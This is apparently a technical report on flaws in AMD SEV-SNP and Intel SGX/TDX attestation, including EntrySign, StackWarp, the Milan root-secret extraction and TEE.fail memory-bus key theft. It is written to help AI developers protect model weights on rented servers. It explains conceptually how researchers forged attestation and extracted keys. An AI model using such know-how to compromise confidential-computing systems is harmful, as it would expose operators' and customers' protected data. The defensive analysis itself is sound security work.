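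This has to happen so early that it requires a new BIOS, the start-up firmware supplied by the computer's manufacturer. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) warns that an operating-system update alone is not a complete fix. It also distinguishes the flaw's two identifiers, CVE-2024-36347 for the weak signature check itself and CVE-2024-56161 for its consequences for SEV. A server with the old BIOS cannot verify AMD's new signature format, so it cannot load the newest microcode. AMD offers such machines a last compatible set from October 2025. A server whose manufacturer never supplied a new BIOS therefore remains vulnerable to EntrySign and lacks any microcode fixes AMD has released since then.

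As a stopgap, the Linux kernel now includes a list of checksums for genuine AMD updates and refuses to load any other update on affected processors. This helps an honest operator whose server is attacked, but it doesn't stop a dishonest operator from running a different kernel.

Companies that distribute AMD's microcode cannot vouch for it either. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-56161* states that the company has very limited or no visibility into vendors' binary files and in most cases just passes them on. EntrySign has, however, made outside study easier. Borrello, Easdon and colleagues (2023) had noted in *CustomProcessingUnit* that manufacturers' secrecy about microcode prevents independent auditing, but Kollenda describes in *The Angry Path to Zen* using unpatched AMD machines to examine the microcode and to build tools for others to do the same.

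### Checking a machine from a distance

A developer cannot inspect the BIOS of a rented server, so it has to rely on the version numbers in the attestation report. On Milan and Genoa, AMD directs customers to the version number of the SNP firmware, which runs on the Secure Processor. EntrySign does not let anyone forge the Secure Processor's firmware. The report also contains a microcode version number, but that would be weak evidence on its own because someone who can forge a microcode update can presumably give it any version number.

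An unpatched server should not be able to produce a valid report with the higher firmware number either. The attestation key changes with the firmware version, so a report that listed the new version but came from a server running the old one would have the wrong signature. This protection depends on the chip's root secret staying hidden, and researchers have since extracted that secret from Milan processors.

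The report lists several sets of version numbers, and the developer has to choose which one to hold to a minimum. Asad and colleagues recommend the "reported" version, which is the one used to derive the signing key. It can be older than the version running, because AMD needs time to issue new certificates after an update. The newest report format also lists which mitigations were active when the virtual machine started and which are active now, so a verifier can tell a server that has applied a fix from one that only has newer firmware.

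If a server received a model key before its operator installed the fix, a good attestation report afterward also cannot show whether anyone had already used EntrySign to copy the weights.

### Other flaws in AMD's hardware and firmware

Researchers have broken SEV-SNP several times in recent years without any AMD signing key. In the cases below, the attacker again controls the host.

CacheWarp, a 2023 attack, let a malicious host undo recent changes to a virtual machine's data, so the machine kept running with outdated values. According to *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026), AMD issued microcode for Zen 3 and fixed the problem on Zen 4.

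StackWarp, which Zhang's team disclosed in January 2026, uses an undocumented processor setting. Most server cores run two threads at once. By changing the setting from one thread, the host can shift the stack pointer of a virtual machine running on the other. The stack pointer tracks where a program keeps its working data.

The RMPocalypse attack became public in October 2025 and affects Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5. SEV-SNP keeps a table of which memory pages belong to which virtual machine, and the host could write to that table while the Secure Processor was still setting it up. *RMPocalypse* (2025) claims this defeats all of SEV-SNP's guarantees, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack worked every time.

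*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026), an attack that ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April 2026, also interferes with start-up. It changes how the chip's internal network routes data, so that the Secure Processor treats the protection as set up when it is not. The attacker can then read and write a virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports, using software alone. A related attack, *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), uses the same network to make the Secure Processor write values the attacker chooses.

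Two other attacks, Mior and Skyfall, still lack complete fixes. The Hacker News (2026) reported that AMD has SEV firmware for Mior and microcode for Skyfall, both dated 12 August, but plans to send manufacturers the accompanying platform firmware only in November and December.

AMD's severity ratings are a poor guide to how much these flaws matter to an AI developer. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates StackWarp 3.2 or 4.6 out of 10, depending on the version of the standard scale, and both scores assume no loss of confidentiality. Yet Zhang and colleagues used StackWarp to recover a private encryption key, log in without a password and run their own code in a virtual machine's kernel. An attacker who could run kernel code on a server with decrypted weights could probably copy them.

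StackWarp also shows that a developer may wait months after a fix is ready before being able to check for it through attestation. AMD had the microcode ready in July 2025 and published its bulletin on 15 January 2026, but added the version numbers for attestation only on 27 February. Until then, a developer could have refused servers that run two threads per core, since attestation reports include that setting and Zhang's team recommended turning it off.

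The microcode numbers for StackWarp can be trusted only on a machine that already has the EntrySign fix, because otherwise the microcode reporting the number might be forged. A developer therefore has to set both minimums. Another flaw in AMD's microcode loader, listed by GCVE (2025) as CVE-2024-21977, could make RDRAND's output less random after an update, because the processor did not clean up fully after loading it.

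The number of published flaws in a vendor's firmware depends on how closely researchers have looked and how much they could see, so AMD's long record doesn't mean that Intel's or NVIDIA's firmware is safer. NVIDIA encrypts its GPU firmware, which makes it harder to inspect, and Intel's products have had failures similar to AMD's. According to Thinkst's abstract, researchers had already bypassed the microcode check on one of Intel's low-power Atom designs, though not on a modern high-performance processor. In September 2026, The Hacker News reported an attack called DDRop that breaks both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, so switching from AMD to Intel would not have protected a developer from it.

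## The root secret extracted from AMD's Milan processors

Requiring a minimum firmware version protects a developer only while each chip's root secret stays hidden, because the chip derives its attestation key from that secret. Anyone who has the secret can sign reports as that chip and claim any firmware version. In May 2026, Shen and Qin, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published a software-only method of extracting the root secret from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP.

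### One key for the life of the chip

SEV, the predecessor of SEV-SNP, gave each processor a single, unchanging attestation key, the Chip Endorsement Key (CEK). In *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019) extracted this key from three Naples-generation AMD processors. They exploited a flaw in how the Secure Processor's operating system checked the signatures of other firmware. AMD had already fixed the flaw, but the processors still accepted older firmware with a valid AMD signature, so an attacker could reinstall the flawed version.

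A firmware update could not undo the theft of a CEK, because the update did not change the key. Customers also couldn't tell from a signature which firmware had produced it.

The stolen key could also be used to attack other machines. Buhren and colleagues describe how an operator could take the key from one processor and use it to pass off unprotected hardware as a genuine SEV server. The customer would find the certificates valid and send its disk encryption key. In another attack, someone with access to the cloud's management tools starts moving a running virtual machine to a destination that holds a stolen CEK. The source server, even if it has no flaw, encrypts the virtual machine's memory in a form that the destination can read.

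AMD told the team that it could retire the key that authenticates the Secure Processor's firmware with an update that changes fuse settings. The team examined ten firmware images from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had done so. Retiring the key might not have helped much against a dishonest operator, who could have declined the update without the customer noticing.

### A key for each firmware version

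SEV-SNP instead signs its reports with the VCEK, a key that changes with the firmware version. A VCEK stolen through flawed firmware therefore becomes useless once customers require the fixed version. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) worked out from AMD's firmware how a chip derives the VCEK.

The method relies on a hash function being easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. Suppose that firmware versions ran only from 0 to 5. The chip would start with the root secret and hash it repeatedly, with each result serving as the secret for the next lower version:

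root secret (version 5) → version 4 → version 3 → version 2 → version 1 → version 0

Firmware at version 3 receives only the version 3 secret. It can hash that secret once to get the version 2 secret, but it would have to reverse the hash to get the version 4 secret. An attacker who breaks into version 3 can therefore get the secrets only for version 3 and below. Someone with the root secret can start at the top of the chain and calculate the secret for every version.

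AMD's version numbers go up to 255, so the real rule is:

secret for version v = SHA-384 applied 255 − v times to the root secret

The chip repeats this procedure for each piece of its firmware in turn, from the bootloader to the microcode. It hashes the bootloader's result once more, with some padding, to get the starting point for the next component's chain. After the last component, it turns the final secret into a signing key. Boot code in the chip's read-only memory carries out the first part and passes on only the results, so the bootloader should never have access to the root secret.

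Because the chains follow one another, a developer has to check the bootloader's version as well as the later ones. Someone who controls an outdated bootloader has its secret and can use it to start all the later chains from the top. They could then sign a report that lists the old bootloader but the highest possible versions of everything else. Buhren and Krachenfels do not count this as a vulnerability, since the report still lists an outdated component that has power over the newer ones. But AMD's minimum for EntrySign on Milan applies to the SNP firmware's version number, and a developer who checked only that number could accept a report from a server with a hijacked bootloader.

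### Extraction with a voltage drop

Buhren and Krachenfels also found a way around the versioned key. They briefly lowered a processor's supply voltage while its read-only boot code was checking AMD's public key. Occasionally this made the processor accept the researchers' own public key and run firmware they had signed. They had labelled this firmware version 255, so the boot code passed it the secret at the top of the chain. From that secret, they calculated a Milan processor's VCEK for every possible combination of firmware versions.

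The attack needed a microcontroller costing about $30 and a programmer costing about $12. After tuning, only about one attempt in 800 succeeded on the Milan chip, but the equipment retried automatically and succeeded after 46.5 minutes on average. The attack also worked on the two earlier generations. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave the researchers no official statement.

Vendors do not normally claim that confidential computing resists physical attacks. That limit is reasonable if the attacker wants to read one particular server's memory, because they would have to tamper with the server inside a guarded building. It is much less reasonable for attestation, because an attacker can buy any processor of the right generation, extract its root secret at home and use the secret to forge reports for a machine somewhere else. Later attacks that tap the memory bus raise the same problem.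 Buhren and Krachenfels concluded that SEV's attestation must be considered broken on all three generations.

### MilanLaunchy: a signature on the wrong data

Shen and Qin extracted the root secret without opening the server. They tested an EPYC 7413, a Milan processor, and assumed an attacker who controls the host's software and can replace the firmware stored on the motherboard. A data-centre operator can do both remotely. The extraction has two stages, which the researchers named MilanLaunchy and BadFuse.

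MilanLaunchy gives the attacker control of the Secure Processor. It builds on a flaw that AMD disclosed in November 2021 without technical details, so Shen and Qin had to study the firmware to find out what had gone wrong. CIRCL's *CVE-2021-26315* (2021), an entry in a public vulnerability database, classes the flaw as insufficient verification of data authenticity.

Milan can load encrypted firmware, and AMD's signature covered the encrypted bytes. The chip checked the signature, decrypted the firmware and ran the result without checking it again. Anyone who could substitute a different decryption key could therefore change the code that the chip ran without invalidating the signature. AMD had protected the decryption key with an HMAC, but the HMAC used the same secret in every Milan chip. As with EntrySign, the check depended on a secret that AMD had put in every chip.

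Other generations avoid the problem. In AMD's Zen 1 design, the signature covers the decrypted code. Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors check a hash of the code after decrypting it.

AMD cannot repair the boot code on existing Milan chips because it is in read-only memory, which is fixed at manufacture. AMD could change only the firmware that the boot code loads. Starting with the firmware package Milan PI 1.0.0.3, it stopped distributing encrypted firmware and raised the bootloader's version number. Neither change stops the attack, because Milan chips cannot block old bootloaders and an operator can always reinstall one.

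The higher version number does make the attack visible, though. A chip hijacked in this way starts with the lowest bootloader version, receives only the secret for that version and cannot sign as a newer one. Shen and Qin consider this an effective defence against MilanLaunchy on its own, and a developer who set a minimum bootloader version would have been safe from it.

### BadFuse: fuses locked against reading but not writing

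BadFuse defeats that defence by obtaining the root secret itself. Once the boot code has read the secret from the fuses, it locks them against further reading until the next power cycle. Shen and Qin tested this lock and it worked, but the chip writes to its fuses through a separate circuit, which AMD had left open to the bootloader. The bootloader legitimately uses this circuit to let a computer manufacturer tie a processor permanently to the manufacturer's own firmware. On Milan, the bootloader could also change the fuses that hold the root secret and the ones that determine whose public key the boot code trusts.

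The researchers describe two ways to use this write access to copy the secret. The first uses an undocumented feature that lets a public key chosen through the fuses override AMD's. Once the attacker's key is in place, the chip accepts firmware the attacker has signed and labelled version 255, and the boot code passes it the top secret, as in the voltage attack. The second infers the root secret from how the chip's derived key responds to changes in the fuses. AMD had designed an error check that could have detected fuse changes, but had not switched it on.

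Either method lets the attacker sign valid reports in that chip's name for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not yet released.

Asad and colleagues attribute the attack to a chain of firmware vulnerabilities, not to a weakness in the key derivation. They are right that nobody has reversed the hash chain, but the derivation depends only on the firmware's version number, not on its signer or contents. Shen and Qin suggest adding the signer's public key to the derivation, so that an attacker's firmware would receive a useless secret even if it claimed to be version 255.

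They also suggest including a hash of the firmware, as NVIDIA's GPUs already do. Updated servers could then no longer sign as an older version, which AMD allows for compatibility, and AMD could no longer issue several releases under one version number. Neither change would prevent the inference method, so AMD would still have to block writes to the secret's fuses or enforce the error check.

### AMD's reply

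Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026. AMD first planned to make it public on 24 February, then asked for a delay until 12 May because the flaw also affected some of its Threadripper PRO workstation processors. The researchers reported BadFuse on 8 April.

On 29 April, AMD replied that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary on this ticket". It reasoned that an attacker must first use MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed. AMD's public notice of 12 May, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), describes MilanLaunchy as a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021 and that is not possible on modern firmware. The notice does not cover BadFuse.

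As AMD says, BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, which does not work on current firmware. But the operator chooses which firmware the server runs. A dishonest operator can install a bootloader from before the 2021 fix, extract the root secret and then forge reports that list the latest version of everything. The old bootloader can still run because the fix only ensured that a genuine report would show its version. A report forged with the root secret shows whatever version the attacker enters and carries a correct signature. A developer who followed AMD's advice and required Milan PI 1.0.0.3 or later would accept the forgery.

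AMD may have meant that it had no useful fix to offer. New firmware would not help, because an attacker would install an older version. AMD could revoke the certificates of chips it knew were compromised, but attackers would be unlikely to reveal which chips those were, and revoking every Milan certificate would also cut off honest users. AMD could still have warned customers that a Milan report no longer proves which firmware a server is running, so that they could decide whether to keep sending model keys to Milan servers.

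AMD responded differently to another of Shen's findings. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), a bulletin from 11 August, covers a way to run code on the Secure Processor in Milan, Genoa and Turin chips. The attack requires physical access, which AMD considers outside SEV-SNP's threat model, but the company had been releasing fixes since November 2025 as an extra precaution. AMD took no action on BadFuse, even though it requires only control over host software, which the threat model assumes an attacker has. The most likely explanation is that firmware could fix the code execution problem but not BadFuse.

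Customers can check for the August fix through a flag in the attestation report. On Milan, someone with the chip's root secret could forge a report with that flag set as easily as they could forge one with a false version number.

### The reach of one chip's secret

The three extractions differ mainly in the access they require.

| Study | Processors | Access required | What the researchers obtained |
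|---|---|---|---|
| Buhren and colleagues, 2019 | Naples | Control of the firmware stored on the motherboard | The chip's fixed key (CEK) |
| Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021 | Naples, Rome and Milan | Physical possession of any one chip | The CEK and, on Milan, the secret behind every VCEK |
| Shen and Qin, 2026 | Milan | Control of the host's software and stored firmware | The secret behind every VCEK |

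None of them obtained AMD's own root key, the ARK. Someone with a chip's root secret can impersonate only that chip, so they would have to repeat the extraction on each additional chip they wanted to impersonate. Shen and Qin demonstrated their attack only on Milan. On Genoa or Turin, an attacker would need a different way into the Secure Processor, and it is unclear whether those chips also leave the root secret's fuses open to writing.

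One chip may be enough to steal a model, however. A key-release service that accepts any genuine AMD processor will send the model key after a single convincing report. The service in NVIDIA's worked example also requires a report from a GPU, but the attacker could presumably attach a genuine GPU to the unprotected machine. Accepting only chips on an approved list would prevent an attacker from using a processor bought elsewhere, but it would not stop the operator of the approved servers, who already has the access that Shen and Qin assume.

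The harm from an extracted root secret may also be less limited to one chip when cloud providers use the VLEK, AMD's alternative key that does not identify the chip. According to Shen and Qin, providers load the VLEK onto a server through a channel that the VCEK protects. Someone with the server's root secret might therefore be able to intercept the VLEK and sign reports that do not identify a chip, though Shen and Qin did not demonstrate this.

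A stolen root secret also remains useful as long as AMD's certificates for that chip are valid, because nobody can replace the secret. BadFuse permanently changes the fuses, so an owner who knew where to look might find traces of it. The voltage attack does not need to change the fuses, so a company that buys a used Milan server may have no way to tell whether a previous owner kept a copy of the chip's root secret.

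## Intel's fused root keys and the claims of 2024 and 2025

Intel's processors also keep root secrets in fuses, but Intel encrypts them first, so someone who reads the fuses needs a second key to use the secrets. Between August 2024 and March 2026, Mark Ermolov, a researcher at the Russian security company Positive Technologies, announced that he had extracted the encrypted secrets and later two keys that Intel uses to encrypt them. He worked on cheap chips that Intel no longer makes, and he has not shown the same result on a Xeon server processor.

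### Two encrypted keys from a Celeron

On 26 August 2024, Ermolov wrote on Twitter that he had extracted both SGX root keys, the Root Provisioning Key and the Root Seal Key. With usable copies, an attacker could use the first key to impersonate the processor and the second to read data that enclaves had saved on it. According to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, the keys came from a low-cost Celeron that Intel had discontinued several years earlier.

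Intel (2024) replied three days later that the extracted key was encrypted, and that anyone who wanted to misuse it would have to break the encryption first. Corentin Lauverjat of Mithril Security, a company that sells confidential-computing software, reached the same conclusion. As Lauverjat, in *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw*, explains, Intel does not officially document this part of SGX, but academic researchers had pieced it together from Intel's patents. The fuses hold both root secrets in encrypted form, and the key that decrypts them, the Global Wrapping Key, is built into the processor's circuits:

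root secret = AES-decrypt(Global Wrapping Key, value in the fuses)

Ermolov had the value in the fuses but not the wrapping key, which is 128 bits long, so nobody could guess it. Lauverjat noted that Ermolov and Intel agreed on this, and told customers they did not need to do anything.

Mithril had built a product on SGX and so had a reason to defend it, but Lauverjat also described the remaining risks. He attributed the leak to microcode that had not properly cleared the two keys. An update can stop further leaks but cannot change what is in the fuses, so an attacker who has already copied the encrypted keys can keep them until someone finds the wrapping key. He expected reading the wrapping key directly from the circuits to be orders of magnitude harder than reading fuses. He thought a software flaw that revealed the wrapping key was the more realistic danger, and wrote that such a flaw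 would let attackers forge Intel attestation.

### Secrets shared by a family of chips

Each chip has its own root secrets because the factory programs the fuses after making the chip. The wrapping key is part of the circuit design, so every chip made from the same mask (the pattern used to print the circuits) shares it.

A stolen root secret lets an attacker impersonate one processor, while a stolen shared key can affect the whole processor family. The damage depends on what the key does. AMD's shared CMAC key was enough by itself to forge microcode for every processor that used it. Intel's wrapping key is less powerful because an attacker still has to extract the encrypted secrets from each chip. But the attacker has to find the wrapping key only once, and if they publish it, others can skip that step.

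Ermolov's announcements cover four keys, two of each kind.

| Key | What it protects or identifies | Which chips share it | Ermolov's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root Provisioning Key | Identifies a processor to Intel for SGX | None, each has its own | August 2024, in encrypted form |
| Root Seal Key | Data that SGX enclaves save on one machine | None, each has its own | August 2024, in encrypted form |
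| Fuse Encryption Key | Fuse secrets of Intel's management engine | All chips of one generation | March 2025, for Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake |
| Global Wrapping Key | The two SGX root secrets | All chips made from one mask | March 2026, for Gemini Lake |

### The management engine's key

The key in the March 2025 report is easy to confuse with the wrapping key, since both encrypt secrets in fuses. Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key* concerns the Converged Security and Management Engine (CSME), a small separate computer inside Intel's chips that runs its own firmware and has access to the machine's memory. The CSME has its own fuse secrets, from which it derives the keys that protect its firmware and data. The report mentions SGX as another user of the same fuse memory, but Ermolov did not claim there to have decrypted the SGX root secrets.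 The 2025 finding therefore did not resolve the objection to the 2024 one.

It did show how a shared key of this kind can leak. Intel encrypts the CSME's secrets at the facility that generates them. This protects them on their way to the factory's programming equipment, and also from someone who takes a finished chip apart and reads its fuses under an electron microscope. Inside a working chip, a hardware component stores the Fuse Encryption Key and passes it to the encryption circuits. The CSME's firmware can trigger the key's use but has no command for reading it.

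Intel assumed that firmware that could only use the key could not learn it. But Ermolov found that code running on the CSME could work out the key's value, because Intel had put the key in a less protected mode. The flaw is in the hardware, so Intel can remove it only in new chips. Ermolov suggested, as speculation, that Intel had bought the encryption circuits from another company and that Intel's firmware developers had misunderstood what the stricter mode allowed. He thought they could have used the stricter mode for this key without losing any function.

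Firmware updates cannot restore security once an attacker has both the Fuse Encryption Key and a chip's encrypted secrets. The CSME normally gets new working keys when Intel raises its firmware's security version, but the attacker can calculate those too. Similarly, someone with a Milan chip's root secret can calculate its attestation key for any firmware version.

#### Intel's debugging module

Positive Technologies also described a way for Intel itself to reach these secrets. The CSME's permanent start-up code normally erases its copy of the fuse secrets and blocks further requests for them before any other firmware runs. It makes an exception for the Intel Debug Launch Module, a program that Intel leaves out of the firmware it distributes to computer manufacturers. Ermolov called this "a real backdoor", because Intel's engineers could use it to extract the secrets from any machine, possibly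 remotely.

Ermolov had never seen a copy of the module and believed that Intel used it only to investigate hardware failures. The accusation therefore rests on what the start-up code permits, and there is no evidence that Intel has misused the module. But if he read the code correctly, any Intel employee with access to the module might be able to extract the CSME's secrets. These are separate from the SGX root secrets that TDX attestation relies on.

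### The wrapping key

Ermolov's claim of 31 March 2026 addresses the objection from 2024. He said he had extracted the Global Wrapping Key from a Gemini Lake chip. Intel described this key as the one that decrypts the device-specific SGX key. If he is right, anyone who has the wrapping key and a Gemini Lake chip's encrypted root secrets can decrypt those secrets and impersonate that chip.

Intel has not explicitly confirmed the extraction, but it revised an advisory first published about a debugging flaw (Intel, 2022) to give the problem its own number, CVE-2026-20709, and credit Ermolov with the research. It classed the flaw as the use of a default cryptographic key in hardware and said it would offer no further mitigations. Intel did not mention a forged quote in either notice, so the last step, using the decrypted secret to pass attestation, remains an inference from how SGX works.

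Intel rated the flaw 5.8 or 6.6 out of 10, depending on the version of the scale. The rating assumes serious harm to the confidentiality and integrity of systems other than the one attacked. In 2024, Intel had said that even a decrypted key would apply only to the individual system under attack. It is true that one chip's key can impersonate only that chip, but a forged quote can harm anyone who believes it, even if their data had never been on the attacked machine.

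Lauverjat had expected Intel to respond to a full compromise by revoking the affected processors, after which customers' checks would reject them automatically. In a forum notice, Intel has so far announced only "informational changes" to its certificate service, which now refers to the advisory for one of the two affected versions of the chip. The notice does not mention revocation. A developer who wants to exclude these chips should therefore set a policy that rejects them, as Lauverjat suggested in 2024 for cautious customers.

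### Intel's objections

Intel answered the 2024 and 2025 claims in similar terms, saying that Ermolov had physical access to his machines and relied on flaws Intel had already fixed, and that the computers' manufacturers had left out protections Intel recommends. Intel's *Fuse Encryption Key* (2025) dates the reports of those flaws to between 2017 and 2021. The flaws let him put the chip into a debugging state that only Intel should be able to unlock.

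At the end of production, the computer's manufacturer is supposed to put the missing protections in place by switching off the chip's manufacturing mode, write-protecting the part of the flash memory that controls access to firmware, and turning on a hardware feature that blocks older firmware versions. Intel says that fully updated machines with these protections are safe from the reported attacks. It recommends its open-source tool CHIPSEC for checking the protections, but the tool has to run on the machine, so a remote customer would have to trust the operator's report of the result.

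The two sides agree on a good deal. Positive Technologies acknowledged in its press release that Intel had already fixed the underlying flaws and that production of the affected chips had ended. It added that the chips remain in cars, e-readers and small computers, and that Intel had rejected its report and refused to reduce the threat. Intel said its analysis had not changed, and did not deny that Ermolov had obtained the keys.

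Intel and Positive Technologies disagree about how much the fixes achieve. Positive Technologies maintains that software patches cannot remedy the loss of the fuse secrets and the key that encrypts them. This is compatible with Intel's claim that its fixes prevent the extraction, since they cannot help after it has happened. Positive Technologies' main scenario is an attack during assembly or repair, when someone could copy the keys and plant malicious CSME firmware without soldering or altering the hardware. Intel's protections would make this harder, but the owner of the finished machine would need to know that they were on before it left the factory or repair shop.

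One factual dispute remains open. Intel understood the press release to mean that Ermolov could now obtain keys from an Apollo Lake machine without combining the older flaws. It said it had determined that the machine's manufacturer had skipped the final manufacturing step, but gave no evidence for this in its announcement.

The objections that an attack requires physical access and a computer with missing protections are weak when the goal is to forge attestation, because the attacker can choose the computer, as in the voltage attack on AMD's Milan chips. The attacker can buy a used computer whose manufacturer skipped the final steps and leave the old firmware in place. Intel's fixes for other people's machines would not prevent this.

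Intel's stronger defence is that only a few old products are affected. heise online called Intel's arguments understandable and judged the 2024 result irrelevant to current confidential-computing servers. heise online and Lauverjat both relied on public statements and existing research, and neither reported repeating the extraction.

heise online also noted that the US government had put Positive Technologies on an embargo list in 2021, and cited a report by the journalist Kim Zetter that the company was accused of supporting cyberattacks by Russian intelligence services. This is no reason to doubt the technical findings. If the accusation is true, however, people with the skill to extract such keys may already work with a government that would prefer to keep a key from a newer chip secret. Published research would then understate what the most capable attackers can do.

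### Xeon processors

None of these announcements shows an extraction from a Xeon processor. The chips confirmed to be connected to the SGX claims are Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh, which Intel sold as Pentium Silver and Celeron. Intel says that Denverton and Apollo Lake share the older flaws but do not support SGX, and that neither the 2024 nor the 2026 claim affects TDX.

Two of Intel's product lists include server hardware, which could suggest otherwise. The list for the 2025 report includes the C620 series of chipsets, which are used with some Xeon processors in servers, but it doesn't include any Xeon processors. The revised advisory lists the Xeon D-2000 series, but Intel limits the wrapping-key problem to Gemini Lake, so that entry must concern the older debugging flaw covered by the same document.

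Positive Technologies warned that newer systems share the design flaw that exposed the Fuse Encryption Key, and that the flaw could become critical if someone found a new way to run code on the CSME. It did not demonstrate such an attack on a newer system. A Xeon is made from a different mask, so Gemini Lake's wrapping key should not decrypt its root secrets. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well Intel protects the corresponding key in a Xeon, because Intel no longer publishes any documentation on the Root Provisioning Key, according to heise online.

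An AI developer that uses TDX could still be vulnerable if it checks quotes carelessly. Certificates for Gemini Lake chips and for TDX servers both descend from Intel's SGX root key, so a valid certificate chain does not prove that a quote came from a server. The key-release service must also check the certificate's processor type and reject any supposed TDX quote from a chip that does not support TDX.

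This check would not stop an attacker who had taken an attestation key from a real Xeon. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes how researchers attacked recent Xeon generations by connecting a device to the memory bus, an attack that does not require the fuse keys Ermolov extracted.

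## Attestation keys taken from up-to-date servers through the memory bus

The attacks on AMD's Milan and Intel's Gemini Lake chips relied on old products or old firmware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere disclosed TEE.fail, an attack through the memory bus, the wiring between a processor and its memory modules. They watched encrypted data on the bus and used it to recover an attestation key from a recent Intel server rated fully up to date by Intel's own checks.

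An attacker gets access to the memory bus with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the motherboard and a memory module. The table compares four such attacks.

| Attack | Year | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What the device does | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | 2025 | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Records data | A signing key for Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 | Under €50 | Redirects reads and writes | Access to memory protected by SGX |
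| TEE.fail | 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records data | A signing key for Intel SGX and TDX |
| DDRop | 2026 | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Discards writes | Control of TDX virtual machines and false measurements |

### Repeated ciphertexts

Server processors with TDX or SEV-SNP encrypt the protected data they send to memory, but the encryption is deterministic. In simplified form:

ciphertext = encrypt(key, address, data)

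Nothing in this formula changes from one write to the next, so a program that writes the same data to the same address twice puts the same ciphertext on the bus twice. Someone watching the bus cannot decrypt the ciphertext but can tell that the value has repeated. If only a few values are possible, the observer can build a dictionary that matches each ciphertext to its value, then use it to read later traffic.

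*Poster*, a summary of TEE.fail for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), calls this encryption a step back from the original SGX on personal computers. The original design was stronger but supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory. Intel switched to a simpler method, AES-XTS, to support up to 1 TB on servers. A server for a large AI model needs more memory than the old limit allowed, so running such a model in a TEE means accepting the weaker encryption.

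WireTap, also from Georgia Tech and Purdue, used a dictionary of this kind against third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, the WireTap researchers obtained an SGX signing key in under 45 minutes, and TEE.fail took about 15 minutes.

TEE.fail, made public on 28 October 2025, showed that servers with DDR5 memory were also vulnerable. They had seemed safer for a few weeks after the DDR4 attacks were published. On 22 October, Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, wrote that those attacks did not directly apply to DDR5 or to TDX, but noted that the researchers had been unable to test TDX because their interposers supported only DDR4. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and its Xeon 6 processors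 as the affected DDR5 platforms. Chuang's team worked with fifth-generation Xeons and AMD's Zen 5.

Researchers had earlier estimated that equipment for watching a memory bus cost around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. They recorded the traffic with an outdated logic analyser, an instrument that captures digital signals. Blockchain projects can therefore no longer defend their use of TEEs by saying, as they often have, that physical attacks need expensive equipment and a controlled laboratory.

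### From one signature to the private key

Chuang's team extracted a server's provisioning certification key (PCK), which one of Intel's enclaves uses to certify the attestation key. SGX and TDX both depend on this enclave, so one stolen PCK undermines both.

The PCK makes signatures by a standard method called ECDSA. For each signature, the program picks a new secret random number, k, and publishes two numbers, r and s. Leaving aside that the arithmetic is modulo a large prime:

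s = (h + r × private key) / k

Here h is the hash of the signed data. Normally both k and the private key are unknown, so nobody can solve the equation. But anyone who learns k for a single signature can calculate the private key.

To calculate r, the program works through k a few bits at a time and looks up an entry in a table for each group of bits. The table is small, so the researchers could build a dictionary of the entries' ciphertexts. They matched the bus traffic to this dictionary to learn which entry the program had used for each group, which revealed those bits of k. They needed to observe only one signing operation to recover the key.

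The attacker has to control the server's operating system as well as attach the interposer. A Xeon needs at least eight memory modules to enable TDX, and the equipment could monitor only one of their channels. The researchers used their control of the operating system to place the relevant data on that channel and to time their recordings. Confidential computing already assumes that the host may be hostile, so the interposer is the only part of the attack outside the usual assumptions.

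Better protection for Intel's signing enclaves would not be enough. In a separate test, Chuang's team used the interposer on Secret Network, a blockchain whose nodes all keep one shared master key inside SGX enclaves. They extracted a private key from one node's own software and used it to obtain the master key, without extracting the server's PCK. A fleet of model servers that share one decryption key has a similar weakness. An attacker could similarly target the key pair that each virtual machine generates to connect to the key-release service, though the researchers did not test this.

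On AMD, the team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a confidential virtual machine. OpenSSL's code takes the same time to run whatever the secret is, which protects against an attacker who measures its speed but not one who sees its memory traffic. Ciphertext Hiding, a feature of AMD's Zen 5 processors, stops a hostile hypervisor from reading encrypted memory but does not protect the wires outside the processor.

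These keys belonged to software inside the virtual machine, not to AMD. A separate Secure Processor produces AMD's attestation reports, which probably makes AMD's attestation key harder to reach this way. TEE.fail therefore threatens the data on an AMD server, but the forged reports described below used an Intel key.

### Forged reports from any computer

A PCK is a number, so a thief can copy it to any computer. Chuang's team generated their own attestation keys, certified them with the stolen PCK and signed quotes with any contents they chose, without needing a TEE. The certificate chain led correctly to Intel's root key because Intel had issued the PCK's certificate to a genuine server.

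The researchers forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and Intel's verification software rated it UpToDate, the highest rating. That rating means only that Intel considers the firmware version on the PCK's certificate to be current. A developer's key-release service would reject this quote because its measurements do not match the expected hash, but a real attacker would copy the expected hash into the quote.

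Keysight notes that each server's key is unique, so a leak exposes only one server's identity, but someone checking a quote cannot know whether the key that signed it has leaked. It calls this "Break Once, Run Everywhere". As with a Milan chip's root secret, one stolen key is enough if the key-release service accepts any genuine server.

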